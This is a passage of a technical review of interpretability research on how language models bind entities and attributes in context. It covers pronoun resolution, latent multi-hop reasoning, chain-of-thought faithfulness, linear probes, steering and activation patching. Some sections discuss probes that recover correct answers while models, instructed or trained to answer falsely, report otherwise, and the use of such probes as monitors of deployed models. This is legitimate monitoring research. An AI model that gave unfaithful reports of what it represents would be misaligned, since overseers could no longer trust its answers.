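Here g, r and s are the pronouns that binding, recency and stereotype predict, and the brackets again equal 1 when true and 0 when false. The similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995 in ten models. The paper describes this as accounting for 91–99.5% of model behaviour, but the measure compares distributions and is not the share of answers predicted correctly. It is also lenient, since recency alone and stereotype alone each reached at least 0.856 in every model.

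Dropping binding from the formula barely reduced the match in most models and improved it in some. The researchers conclude that most of the signal comes from recency and stereotype. But the formula is biased towards that conclusion because it gives recency and stereotype each a separate weight for every pronoun, and gives binding only one weight. A general preference for "he", for instance, could count as an effect of recency or stereotype.

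In their last experiment, they switched off attention heads. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, removing 11 heads that seemed to retrieve an occupation together with its pronoun reduced accuracy from 94% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads had little effect. Similar removals had large effects in two other models but almost none in Llama-3.1-8B. In the paper's example for this test, the technician's pronoun is "he", so these heads could just as easily be supplying the stereotypical pronoun as the one the text links to the technician. Texts about technicians who use "she" or "they" would distinguish these two explanations.

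Together, the experiments are good evidence that recency controls part of the choice through its own directions. They don't show how much of the rest comes from what the text said about the technician.

### Descriptions without a name

A description can identify a thing without naming it. In *Before the Word* (Cárdenas Piepereit, November 2026), three small models (Qwen2-0.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini) had to name 200 everyday objects from descriptions. A description of a stethoscope, for example, might say that doctors use it to listen to the heart.

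Sometimes a model failed to produce an object's name but picked the right description from four options when given the name. This happened for 65 objects in Qwen2, 33 in SmolLM2 and 39 in Phi-3. The question was whether the description had produced anything related to the name in these cases.

Cárdenas Piepereit first compared the vector just before the answer with the vectors for the object's name and ten control names. The score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right name is the most similar, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. Random guessing would score 0.27 on average. At their best layers, the three models scored 0.76, 0.90 and 0.91, so the vector after a description resembles the vector for the right name well before the model produces that name.

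He then patched activations from a description into a prompt that contained only "this object", and measured the change in the log probability of the name. An increase of 1 multiplies the probability by about 2.7. At half depth, copying the vectors of every token in the description raised the log probability by at least 7 more than copying those of an unrelated description. But copying every vector is almost the same as inserting the description itself, so the model could still have worked out the name from it afterwards.

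Patching only the final vector is more informative:

| Layer patched | Gain over unrelated descriptions | Gain over a similar object's description |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway through the model | 0.06 to 0.15 | −0.20 to −0.01 |
| Three quarters through | 4.58 to 13.11 | 0.70 to 4.28 |

Halfway through the model's layers, the vector has almost no effect on the name. Three quarters of the way through, it clearly favours the right object, even over a similar one. Information in the middle layers can therefore resemble the name before it has much influence on naming. It may need further processing before it influences the answer, or the model may rely on the description's own tokens until the later layers.

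To examine the failures, Cárdenas Piepereit paired objects that a model could not name with similarly familiar objects that it could. The patched descriptions raised the probability of the name by 1.5 to 2.5 units less for the unnamed objects, but the similarity scores did not differ significantly. Name information therefore seems weaker, but not absent, when naming fails. With 15 to 34 pairs per model, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in similarity.

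The study also compared the vectors for a description and its paraphrase, which is its closest test of two expressions for one thing. In SmolLM2, the match was worse for objects the model could not name (0.78) than for those it could (0.93). In Phi-3, it was about the same for both groups (0.87 and 0.83). The difference in SmolLM2 did not hold in every check, and Qwen2 had too few pairs to draw a conclusion.

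### Questions with an unstated middle step

To resolve "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", a model must identify the singer as Stevie Wonder and then identify his mother. The text never names him, so the model can't copy his name. Both steps draw on facts in the weights, whereas a lookback retrieves information from the text.

A model could also answer without identifying him, if it had learned a direct association between the song and the mother's name. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) therefore tested each step separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* They used 45,595 questions of 52 types and three sizes of Llama 2.

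To test the first step, they took the vector at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it directly into probabilities for the next token. They used the log probability of "Stevie" as a recall score and compared it with the score for "Stevie" after "the singer of 'Thriller'". If the model never identified the singer, the "Superstition" phrase should score higher about half the time. In the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored higher up to 71% of the time, and the rate was higher in larger models.

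The word "Superstition" might make the model recall Stevie Wonder regardless of the rest of the phrase. So the researchers also changed the relation, for example to "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". The original phrase had a higher recall score than the changed one up to 63% of the time. This is better evidence that the model combines the song with the relation, though the effect is modest.

For the second step, they edited the activations to raise the recall score and checked whether the model's predictions moved towards those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". This happened in about 60% of cases, against 50% by chance. Both steps worked as expected in about 40% of cases, against 25% by chance. The second step did not improve with model size, although recall of the middle entity did.

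Results varied widely around these averages. For up to 23% of the question types, both steps worked in more than 80% of cases. Whether the model uses the middle entity therefore depends on the kind of question, even though the form of the task stays the same. Yang and colleagues also note that the route they tested may not be the main one that determines the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, asked where in the model the two steps happen. Their example is "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the unstated person is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They left out questions that the model could answer from "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", which removes the most obvious shortcuts. They studied failures on questions where the model could answer each step separately but not the two together.

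To test whether a vector encodes Lennon, the researchers inserted it into a different prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents. If one of three generated descriptions was of Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. The table gives the results for the vector at "Imagine", with the average layer at which the middle entity first appeared.

| Model | Present when the answer was right | Present when it was wrong | First layer, right | First layer, wrong |
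|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

The final answer first appeared at the last token, on average about four to nine layers after the middle entity. This is the expected order if the model identifies Lennon first and then looks up his wife.

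The middle entity was present nearly as often in the failures as in the successes, so failing to identify Lennon can't be the usual reason for a wrong answer. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model often identifies him too late. The facts needed for the second step may be in layers that have already run, and a transformer can't go back to them. The measured timing only partly supports this explanation. The middle entity appeared later in the failures than in the successes in four of the six models, though by only 0.2 layers in one of them, and earlier in the other two.

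In a better test, which they call back-patching, they took a vector from a later layer, put it at the same position in an earlier layer of the same run, and let the model continue from there. The intervening layers then processed the later layer's result a second time. For up to 66% of the failed questions, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

This shows that many failures are not due to missing facts, since the experiment added no information from outside the run. But the 66% includes every question that at least one back-patch can repair, and finding one that works requires knowing the answer. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, and with that many attempts, some repairs will be luck. A fair test would compare these repairs with those from an equally large number of other disturbances to the same run.

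Neither study replaced one middle entity with another. If an experimenter replaced the activations for Stevie Wonder with those for another singer, and the model then named that singer's mother, this would clearly show that the model had used the middle entity to find the answer. Raising a recall score or repeating some layers leaves more room for other explanations. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current models succeed.

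### Writing the middle step down

A model that reasons in writing can state the middle entity in its text. If it writes "The singer is Stevie Wonder", his name becomes part of the input, and every layer can process it. Back-patching provides this second pass artificially, but someone has to choose the layers.

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, examined this with arithmetic, where each step has a definite value. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which B corresponds to the unstated singer. After seeing three worked examples, the model restates the equations, derives B = 5, substitutes it to get A = 1 + 5, and ends with A = 6.

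The researchers trained a linear probe for every token position, layer and variable to predict the variable's value. They trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000, with no overlap in the sums. In Qwen2.5-7B, before the chain began, the best probe for B was right 50.5% of the time and the best for A only 17.9%. During the chain, accuracy rose to 100% for B and at least 97% for A, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. The order of events was the same in eight other models.

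Probes could read a variable's value before the model began its chain of thought if the problem stated that value outright, as in "B = 2". For variables the answer didn't require, probe accuracy never exceeded 44%. So the model seems to compute mainly the values it needs, and to do so as it writes, much as models in the box task collect a box's contents only once the question names that box.

Patching supported this. The researchers kept the written chain fixed and replaced activations with those from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. Patching the chain could change the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the equations in the original problem had little effect. Each value depended mostly on the step just before it. For example, B = 5 depended mostly on the activations at "B = 2 + 3" in the chain and hardly at all on those at the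 same equation in the problem.

The null result for the original problem is weaker evidence, because the chain had already restated the equations, so later tokens could read from that nearer copy. The probe results are the main reason to think an early, complete answer is unlikely.

Kudo and colleagues call the chains faithful, meaning only that the final answer depends on them. They did not test whether the model's state before the chain determined the chain's content, and the worked examples showed the model exactly which steps to write. They also note that a model may have the answer before it writes the chain when a question needs no step-by-step work.

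Restating a problem therefore lets the model start the later step from a name or value it has just written. Otherwise, the model must identify Stevie Wonder in one layer and look up his mother in a later one, or keep two bindings at a single word, as in the sentences about who prepares and who consumes the food. None of these studies applied Kudo and colleagues' design to two-step questions about people. One could have the model write "The singer is Stevie Wonder", patch only the activations at his name with those for another singer, and see whose mother the model names.

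## Correct binding inside, wrong answer outside

Most of the interventions so far used questions that the model had answered correctly. If a model wrongly says that Bob is tall after reading "Alice is tall. Bob is cool.", it may have failed to bind the trait to Alice, or it may have bound it correctly and still given the wrong name. A probe that finds the right binding on such a trial seems to favour the second explanation, but it doesn't establish that the model had the information and didn't use it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give a counterexample to that inference in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

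### Propositional probes

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, wanted to recover whole statements from a model's activations. For "Alice lives in Laos. Bob lives in Peru.", their method should produce LivesIn(Alice, Laos) and LivesIn(Bob, Peru). Training one classifier for every possible statement would take far too many, so they build each statement from parts:

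1. Simple probes go through the tokens and label each as a particular name, country, occupation or food, or as none of these.
2. For each attribute they find, a similarity score picks the name with the best-matching tag.

The score for tokens s and t is

d(s, t) = hₛᵀ U S² Uᵀ hₜ

where the columns of U span the part of the activations that holds the tags, and S gives more weight to the directions that matter most.

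To find U, they started from texts in which they had erased the difference between the two tags, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then considered adding a small vector x to one name and y to its country, with the opposite changes to the other pair. The resulting probability of the right answer, F(x, y), rises above 0.5 only when x and y work as matching tags, so the second derivative of F with respect to x and y shows which directions the model treats as a match. Swapping two names' activations within just 50 of the 5,120 directions also swapped their countries in the model's answers, even in texts with three people.

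The main tests used Tulu-2-13b, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 2. Each text gives a country, an occupation and a food for each of two people, making six statements in all. The researchers trained the probes on template sentences and also tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They scored each list of statements by dividing the number it shared with the true list by the number of different statements in the two lists combined. A list of six statements with four right scores 4/8, or 0.5.

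| Text | Model's answers | Propositional probe |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with an instruction to answer the opposite | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Stories, with the same instruction | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, with the same instruction | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer them wrongly | 0.00 | 0.68 |

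In the last four rows, the answers no longer match the text, but the probe's output largely still does. Feng and colleagues conclude that models often give unfaithful reports of text they represent faithfully.

The models in these rows may still have used the correct binding, since a model may need the right answer in order to give the opposite one. The model trained to answer wrongly never gave a correct answer, which would be unlikely if it were picking between the two people's attributes at random. Swapping the tags would help test this, because the wrong answers should change if the model uses the binding to avoid the right ones.

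In a third setting, the text stated the genders of two people with stereotypically male or female occupations. When the text went against the stereotype, both the model's answers and the probe were less accurate, though the probe was less affected. The stereotype seems to influence the binding as well as the answer.

The method was less reliable with three people, where the similarity score didn't clearly separate the second from the third. Feng and colleagues published their work at ICLR in 2025. The later studies of binding errors are preprints, and most of the texts they use are synthetic.

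### Errors of format and errors of selection

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (February 2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes, which models made without being told to mislead. In the first task, the text assigns "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler after each, and then asks for KEY1. In the second, it assigns three values to one key and asks for the first. The tasks use about 50 candidate words, and in most of the experiments the filler repeats a wrong candidate 12 times.

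They separate two kinds of error by comparing logits, written z:

format margin = highest z among the candidates − highest z among all other tokens

selection margin = z of the right word − highest z among the other candidates

If the format margin is negative, the model's next token isn't one of the candidates. If the format margin is positive and the selection margin is negative, the model has picked the wrong candidate, which is a selection error. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B was right on 10.7% of trials in the first task, and 65% of its errors were selection errors. At 512 tokens, this share was 98%.

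Karim and colleagues conclude that selection errors dominate when the task is hard, but this depends on the filler. When they filled the gap with one repeated token instead of a repeated wrong candidate, 99% of the errors at 512 tokens were format errors. The repeated wrong candidate therefore seems to cause the selection errors.

They then trained a linear probe on the final-layer vector at the answer position. On selection errors in the first task, the probe found the right word 74% of the time after 256 tokens of filler and 39% after 512, compared with 2% for guessing. For the second task, the figures were 35% and 12%. A probe on a middle layer reached at most 8% across the same four conditions.

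A probe could reach such scores by a simpler method than finding a binding. The template's question is always about the first key, so the probe could learn to pick the first value, or the value that the filler doesn't repeat. Either rule would give the right word without any information about which key the question concerns.

With a gap of 1,024 tokens, restating the binding in the filler every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 in the first task, and from 0% to 76% in the second. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct gained almost nothing at 2,048 tokens in the second task, where Karim and colleagues found that it had stopped answering in the right format.

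So the model could do the task when the binding was near, but that doesn't establish that it still had the binding at 1,024 tokens without the reminder. The probe results stop at 512 tokens, and the probe's accuracy had already fallen by nearly half between 256 and 512. The reminder could have replaced lost information just as well as it could have helped the model use information it still had.

Karim and colleagues also designed two control reminders, one with irrelevant content and one with the wrong value, but they report results only for the reminder with the true binding.

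### Changing only the question

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, September 2026) controls for the simpler explanation. Each text pairs eight nouns with eight action words and adds 64 random tokens, and the model must then name the action word paired with one of the nouns. The pairs are new in every trial, so the model can't know them from training. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found that order of mention becomes an imprecise guide in long lists, which may cause some of the mistakes here.

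The researchers tested 16 open models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a probe on 200 trials, chose which layer to probe using another 200, and measured accuracy on a third set of 200. They compared the probe with a random guess among the eight action words in the text, which is right 12.5% of the time.

Fourteen models made enough mistakes to measure. On the trials they got wrong, the probe found the right word 32% of the time on average, 19.6 percentage points above the baseline (95% interval 10.1 to 29.6). It found the right word on 65% of OPT-1.3B's mistakes but did no better than the baseline for two other models.

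The control kept the list fixed and varied the question across all eight nouns. A probe that detects only which words are present, or which came last, would give the same answer every time and be right once in eight. The actual probes' answers changed to match the question, with an average margin of 0.371 over the baseline. This control checks whether a probe's reading depends on the question, unlike a control task with random labels, which checks whether the probe has memorised its answers. Because it covers all trials, including those the model got right, it is less direct evidence about the mistakes.

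Looking only at the model's mistakes also favours the probe, because the model's accuracy on them is zero by definition. If two readers are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the second will be right on about 60% of the questions the first misses, even though neither is the better reader.

The accuracies over all trials help separate these cases. Pythia-1.4B answered correctly 26% of the time, while its probe followed the question 71% of the time, so the probe recovers much more than the model's answers show. Qwen2.5-7B answered correctly 57% of the time and its probe only 52%. The probe was still right on 28% of the model's mistakes, but this may only mean that the two fail on different trials.

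### Detecting errors and repairing them

If the probe is often right when the model is wrong, a disagreement between them is a warning. With p for the probe's confidence, Ravulapalli and colleagues score each answer as

c = p if the probe and the model agree

c = −p if they disagree

A low score suggests an error. Such scores are measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. On average, c improved AUROC by 0.079 over the model's own confidence. The probe's confidence without the comparison added only 0.003, which makes sense because a probe can be confident of the right word while the model says another.

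In all six models tested, c still outperformed the model's confidence when the vocabulary, the filler or the filler's length changed. However, c was only 0.025 better than predictive entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidates, and that difference could be due to chance. Entropy can be computed without labelled data or access to activations.

The next step was to steer the model towards the probe's reading. The researchers took the average vector for each action word, and where the two disagreed they added

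h′ = h + α‖h‖ · u

at the last token of the question, where u is the unit vector pointing from the average for the model's word to the average for the probe's word. With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation itself. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. Two other versions served as controls, one with a random direction of the same length and one that pointed to the right answer whatever the probe found.

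This experiment used six pairs and a longer filler:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Errors repaired, probe's reading | Errors repaired, random | Errors repaired, right answer | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 75% | 67% | 8% | 94% | 93% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32% | 69% | 65% | 7% | 88% | 79% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 49% | 76% | 63% | 3% | 96% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36% | 47% | 29% | 6% | 54% | 79% |
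| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32% | 42% | 31% | 5% | 94% | 64% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 25% | 29% | 10% | 2% | 18% | 86% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 89% | 91% | 38% | 4% | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89% | 90% | 52% | 18% | 100% | 94% |

The average gain was 16.8 percentage points. The random direction repaired far fewer errors, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model.

The version of the edit aimed at the right answer helps to explain the weak results. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it repaired 94% of errors, so the edit could control the answer, and the probe must often have selected the wrong word. In DeepSeek-Coder, it repaired only 18%, so editing that layer had little influence on the answer, whichever word the probe selected.

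Restating the probe's reading in the prompt also raised accuracy, by an average of 20.5 points across six models, while a wrong value in the same format lowered it by 9.6 points. Karim and colleagues' results lack this comparison with a wrong value, and it suggests that the content of such a reminder matters more than the repetition. For DeepSeek-Coder, the gain was 41 points, in a different version of the task and with a probe on a different layer.

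When the researchers repeated the repair with new code and a fixed layer, it corrected at most 19% of the errors in four small models outside the Pythia family. Even when given the right answer, it corrected only 13–38% of the errors in those models. The probe also did poorly on errors when a later instruction had replaced a binding, or when the binding held only in one part of the text. Similarly, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that probes in the box task recovered a box's opening contents 54–87% of the time but its current contents only 0–29% of the time. The good results therefore concern bindings that stay as the text first states them.

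### A wrong answer from informative scores

Karim and colleagues offer a formal argument that the binding went unused. They measure information by how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, written I. If V is the right word, H the model's final state and Y the candidate it prefers, then I(V; H) is the available information and I(V; Y) the used information. For any probe f,

I(V; H) − I(V; Y) ≥ I(V; f(H)) − I(V; Y)

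because a probe can't add information to the state it reads. They infer that when a probe's reading is more informative about the right word than the model's choice is, the model has provably failed to use available information.

The inequality is correct, but the conclusion rests on what counts as used. The counterexample from Ravulapalli and Chadha has a label Z that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a state that equals Z, and two logits, (0, Z − 2):

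| Right answer, Z | State | Logit for 0 | Logit for 1 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The model always answers 0, so it is wrong whenever Z is 1. A probe on the state gets Z right in all of those cases. By Karim and colleagues' measure, all of the information is available and none is used. But the second logit is −2 for one value of Z and −1 for the other, so a decoder given only the logits would be as accurate as the probe.

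If this model sampled its answer from its probabilities, it would output 1 about 12% of the time when Z is 0 and 27% of the time when Z is 1. Adding 1.5 to the logit for 1 in every case would make all its top answers correct, even though a constant contains no information about Z. The information had therefore already reached the output scores and changed them in the right direction, but a fixed bias toward 0 kept it from changing the top choice.

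So a probe that is more accurate than the model's answers doesn't show that the later layers ignored or lost the information. The information is still unused in the narrower sense that the top answer in the example doesn't depend on Z. But this follows from the wrong answers and adds little to the observation that a probe succeeded.

The difference matters for explaining Karim and colleagues' errors. Their filler repeats the wrong candidate, which could raise that candidate's logit regardless of the binding. Feng and Steinhardt corrected for this kind of preference by subtracting each candidate's median score. The same correction would show how many of the selection errors come from a bias that outweighs the binding.

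A fairer comparison would set the probe against a decoder trained on the logits. With R for the final state, S for the logits and Ẑ for the top answer,

H(Z | R) ≤ H(Z | S) ≤ H(Z | Ẑ)

where H here means the uncertainty about Z that remains. A probe compared with the model's answer measures the whole distance from the first term to the last. Only the first gap would show that information disappeared between the state and the scores.

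Ravulapalli and Chadha trained both kinds of decoder on Pythia-1.4B, with six pairs per text and different wording in training and testing. On 193 mistakes by the fully trained model, the two decoders had nearly the same log loss, which penalises confident errors. The logits decoder did better by 0.007, with an interval from 0.179 in its favour to 0.162 in favour of the state decoder.

This null result is weak. On the mistakes, the decoder on the state named the right word 14% of the time and the decoder on the logits 18%, while a guess among the six words in the text would be right 17% of the time. Neither decoder recovered the binding, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of information. Ravulapalli and Chadha acknowledge that the small training set and the change of wording limit what the result shows.

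The comparison also covers only the last step of the computation. The probes used for the repairs often read from layers well before the end, and in Pythia-1.4B a probe on the best layer was 32 points more accurate than one on the last layer. The binding could become harder to recover between those layers and the last, for reasons the counterexample doesn't cover.

A better example comes from a test of six real models, which had to track the value of a variable through Python programs. When a model gave the wrong value, a probe recovered the right one at a rate well above the baseline. But the right value was the model's second choice in 29–41% of cases, and the probe did not beat the logits for any of the six models.

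### Two failures to correct

Two other preprints from 2026 report that errors probes can detect are hard to correct. Neither is about binding, and each differs from the successful repairs in ways that could explain the difficulty.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave models 400 messages and case descriptions from patients, 144 of which described a hazard that needed urgent attention. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised 65 (45%) of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers call this 53-percentage-point difference a gap between knowledge and action.

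That subtraction mixes two measures. AUROC measures how well a score ranks the cases, while 45% is the share of hazards the model reports at its own threshold. The logits in the counterexample rank the cases perfectly (an AUROC of 1), yet the model never answers "1". Part of the probe's success may also come from the source of the texts. Doctors wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real messages. A probe that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of about 0.83.

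The researchers tried four methods to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as combinations of many features. The other two added a direction to the activations.

| Edit | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
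| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts suppressed | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts suppressed | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, hazard features set to typical levels | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, patch along a correction direction | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only the last edit clearly helped, and it left 76% of the errors in place. Editing the hazard features changed no outcome in either direction, even at double strength, so that edit may have been too weak to affect the answer. The steering vector pointed from missed hazards to recognised ones, and it had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the probe's direction, which separates hazards from harmless cases.

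In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 trivia questions. They trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong, and steered the models along the direction that separated right answers from wrong ones. Steering corrected no errors in any model at any of the six strengths they tried.

The direction could hardly have done what the successful repairs did, because Roy and colleagues' probe predicts only whether an answer is likely to be wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe identifies a word, which gives each trial its own target. Pushing a model away from "likely to be wrong" doesn't specify who wrote a novel, and if that fact is missing from the model's weights, no direction of this kind can supply it. Roy and colleagues also didn't test an edit aimed at the right answer, so their results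 can't show whether an edit at that point could have changed the reply. They leave open whether the direction is merely correlated with errors or the edit was badly calibrated.

The successes and failures are therefore compatible. A probe helped repair errors when the text contained the answer, the probe could identify it, and the edit affected the reply. Ravulapalli and colleagues did not try their method on either of the other tasks and do not claim it would work there.

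### What a monitor can infer

A monitor for a deployed model has to flag answers that don't match the text, but it doesn't have to explain the errors. When an answer disagrees with a tested probe, that is evidence of a mismatch, whether or not the model used the binding. The strength of the evidence depends on how often the model errs.

The figures for Qwen2.5-14B, which was 89% accurate, imply that the probe and the model's answer disagreed in about 48 of 400 test trials. Steering towards the probe's reading corrected roughly 23 wrong answers but made roughly 20 right ones wrong. A monitor that treated every disagreement as an error would have raised almost as many false alarms as correct ones.

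Agreement between the probe and the model is weaker evidence that both are right than it seems, because both draw on the same activations. In the texts about gender, a stereotype biased both in the same direction. If a binding changes partway through a text, both may give the old one.

A disagreement between the probe and the model's answer doesn't justify saying that the model knows the right answer and is hiding it. The right word may be a close second in the logits, the model may be following an instruction to answer falsely, or the probe may be combining cues in a way that no later layer does. An easy way to look for the first is to check where the probe's word ranks in the logits.

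Roy and colleagues found that a simple measure of the output, the model's confidence in its answer, predicted errors better than their probe did in the five models with at least 410 million parameters. For Pythia-6.9B, the AUROC was 0.76 for confidence and 0.66 for the probe. A probe can give an earlier warning, because it can be applied to the activations before the model produces the first word of its answer. But after correcting for the number of tests, the evidence that their probes worked best at that point held up in only one of the seven models.

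A probe also becomes less accurate as developers continue to train the model. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested one probe as a model went through successive stages of training on code, and its accuracy fell from 86% to 71%. A probe that they retrained at each stage fell only to 79%, so about half of the loss came from using the old probe. Whoever runs such a monitor has to retest it after each update, including on wrong answers, which a good model rarely gives. On the list of eight pairs, Qwen2.5-14B made about four mistakes in 200 trials.

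## What a successful or failed intervention proves

Editing a model's activations doesn't prove whether the model uses the edited information. Researchers usually conclude that it does if the answer changes as predicted, and that it doesn't if the answer stays the same. But the edit can change the answer through a mechanism the model doesn't ordinarily use, and the answer can stay the same because the edit left another copy of the information intact.

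### A patch that opens an unused route

The first problem arises when researchers patch only part of an activation, as in the pronoun study. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call it an interpretability illusion. To patch along one direction, given by a vector v of length 1, an experimenter transfers only the difference between the two runs along v:

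h′ = h_target + (v · h_source − v · h_target) v

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, with values invented for this example. The first is 1 when Alice is the tall one and −1 when Bob is, but the later layers don't use it. The second is 0 in every ordinary text, but if it were changed, the later layers would add four times its value to the lead of "Alice" over "Bob". The model answers "Who is tall?" without using either number.

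In the target text Bob is tall, so the activation is (−1, 0), and the other route puts "Alice" 2 logits behind. In the source text Alice is tall, so the activation is (1, 0).

| Patch | Activation afterwards | Lead of "Alice" |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| First number only | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Second number only | (−1, 0) | −2 |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | −2 |
| Diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | +2 |

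Along the diagonal, the source scores 1/√2 and the target −1/√2. The difference is √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1). This transfers the variation in the first number to the second, which affects the later layers. The patched model outputs "Alice", as predicted, although neither number contributes to its ordinary answers. A search for the direction with the largest effect will pick the diagonal.

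Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model. In the test sentences, Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which of the two names to avoid, and that heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups and seemed to contribute little.

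The researchers nevertheless used distributed alignment search, the trained method from the pronoun study, to look for one direction inside that MLP and another in the residual stream. They tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. The second column below gives the average reduction in the right name's lead, so a value above 100% means the wrong name was ahead on average.

| Patched at layer 8 | Reduction in the lead | Answers switched |
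|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, trained direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, trained direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP's 3,072 internal numbers pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of their dimensions can't affect anything later. Without the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions, most of the effect disappears. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the right answer. In the residual stream, the three versions roughly agree. (There, the ignored part is the part that the main name-copying heads can't read.)

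The illusion doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned, because the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and still found a direction with a stronger effect. They recommend searching in the residual stream, where information from earlier components can't bypass the patch at that position.

A whole-vector patch inserts an activation that the model computed for a real text, so it doesn't create one like (0, 1). The studies of lookbacks and of the two entity slots patch whole tokens, so they largely avoid this problem, although the combination of patched and unpatched tokens can still be unusual. Creating an activation like (0, 1) is a greater risk with the trained subspaces for pronouns.

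### Whether the illusion is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a direction can be good even if later weights ignore part of it. Inputs can make activations vary along dimensions that the next component doesn't read.

Wu and colleagues use a toy network from the original paper as their example. It turns an input x into the hidden numbers (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. The third number carries the signal, and patching it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of the third number's direction that the output ignores, patching raised the output to only 1.8, so the test seemed to wrongly rule out the third number.

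Removing the ignored part leaves a vector shorter than 1, and the result of the calculation depends on whether its length is then restored to 1. Wu and colleagues patched with the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues patch along the line that this vector spans, which means restoring its length, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues remark that restoring the length would strengthen their case, but it removes the discrepancy.

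However, their broader doubt still stands. Removing the ignored part of the misleading diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same line, so the diagonal also passes the corrected test. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It can be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP has 768 outputs instead of one.

Wu and colleagues also regard switching 4.2% of the answers as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, so shifting the lead by half is a large effect for a single component. The two papers agree about the residual stream, where Wu and colleagues' search switched 70% of the answers at the same layer.

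Wu and colleagues' reply is more convincing on a second task, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts to make GPT-2 XL place, for example, the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Such a direction may only reproduce the source run's answer. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on others, as Makelov and colleagues did for the name task but not for the facts.

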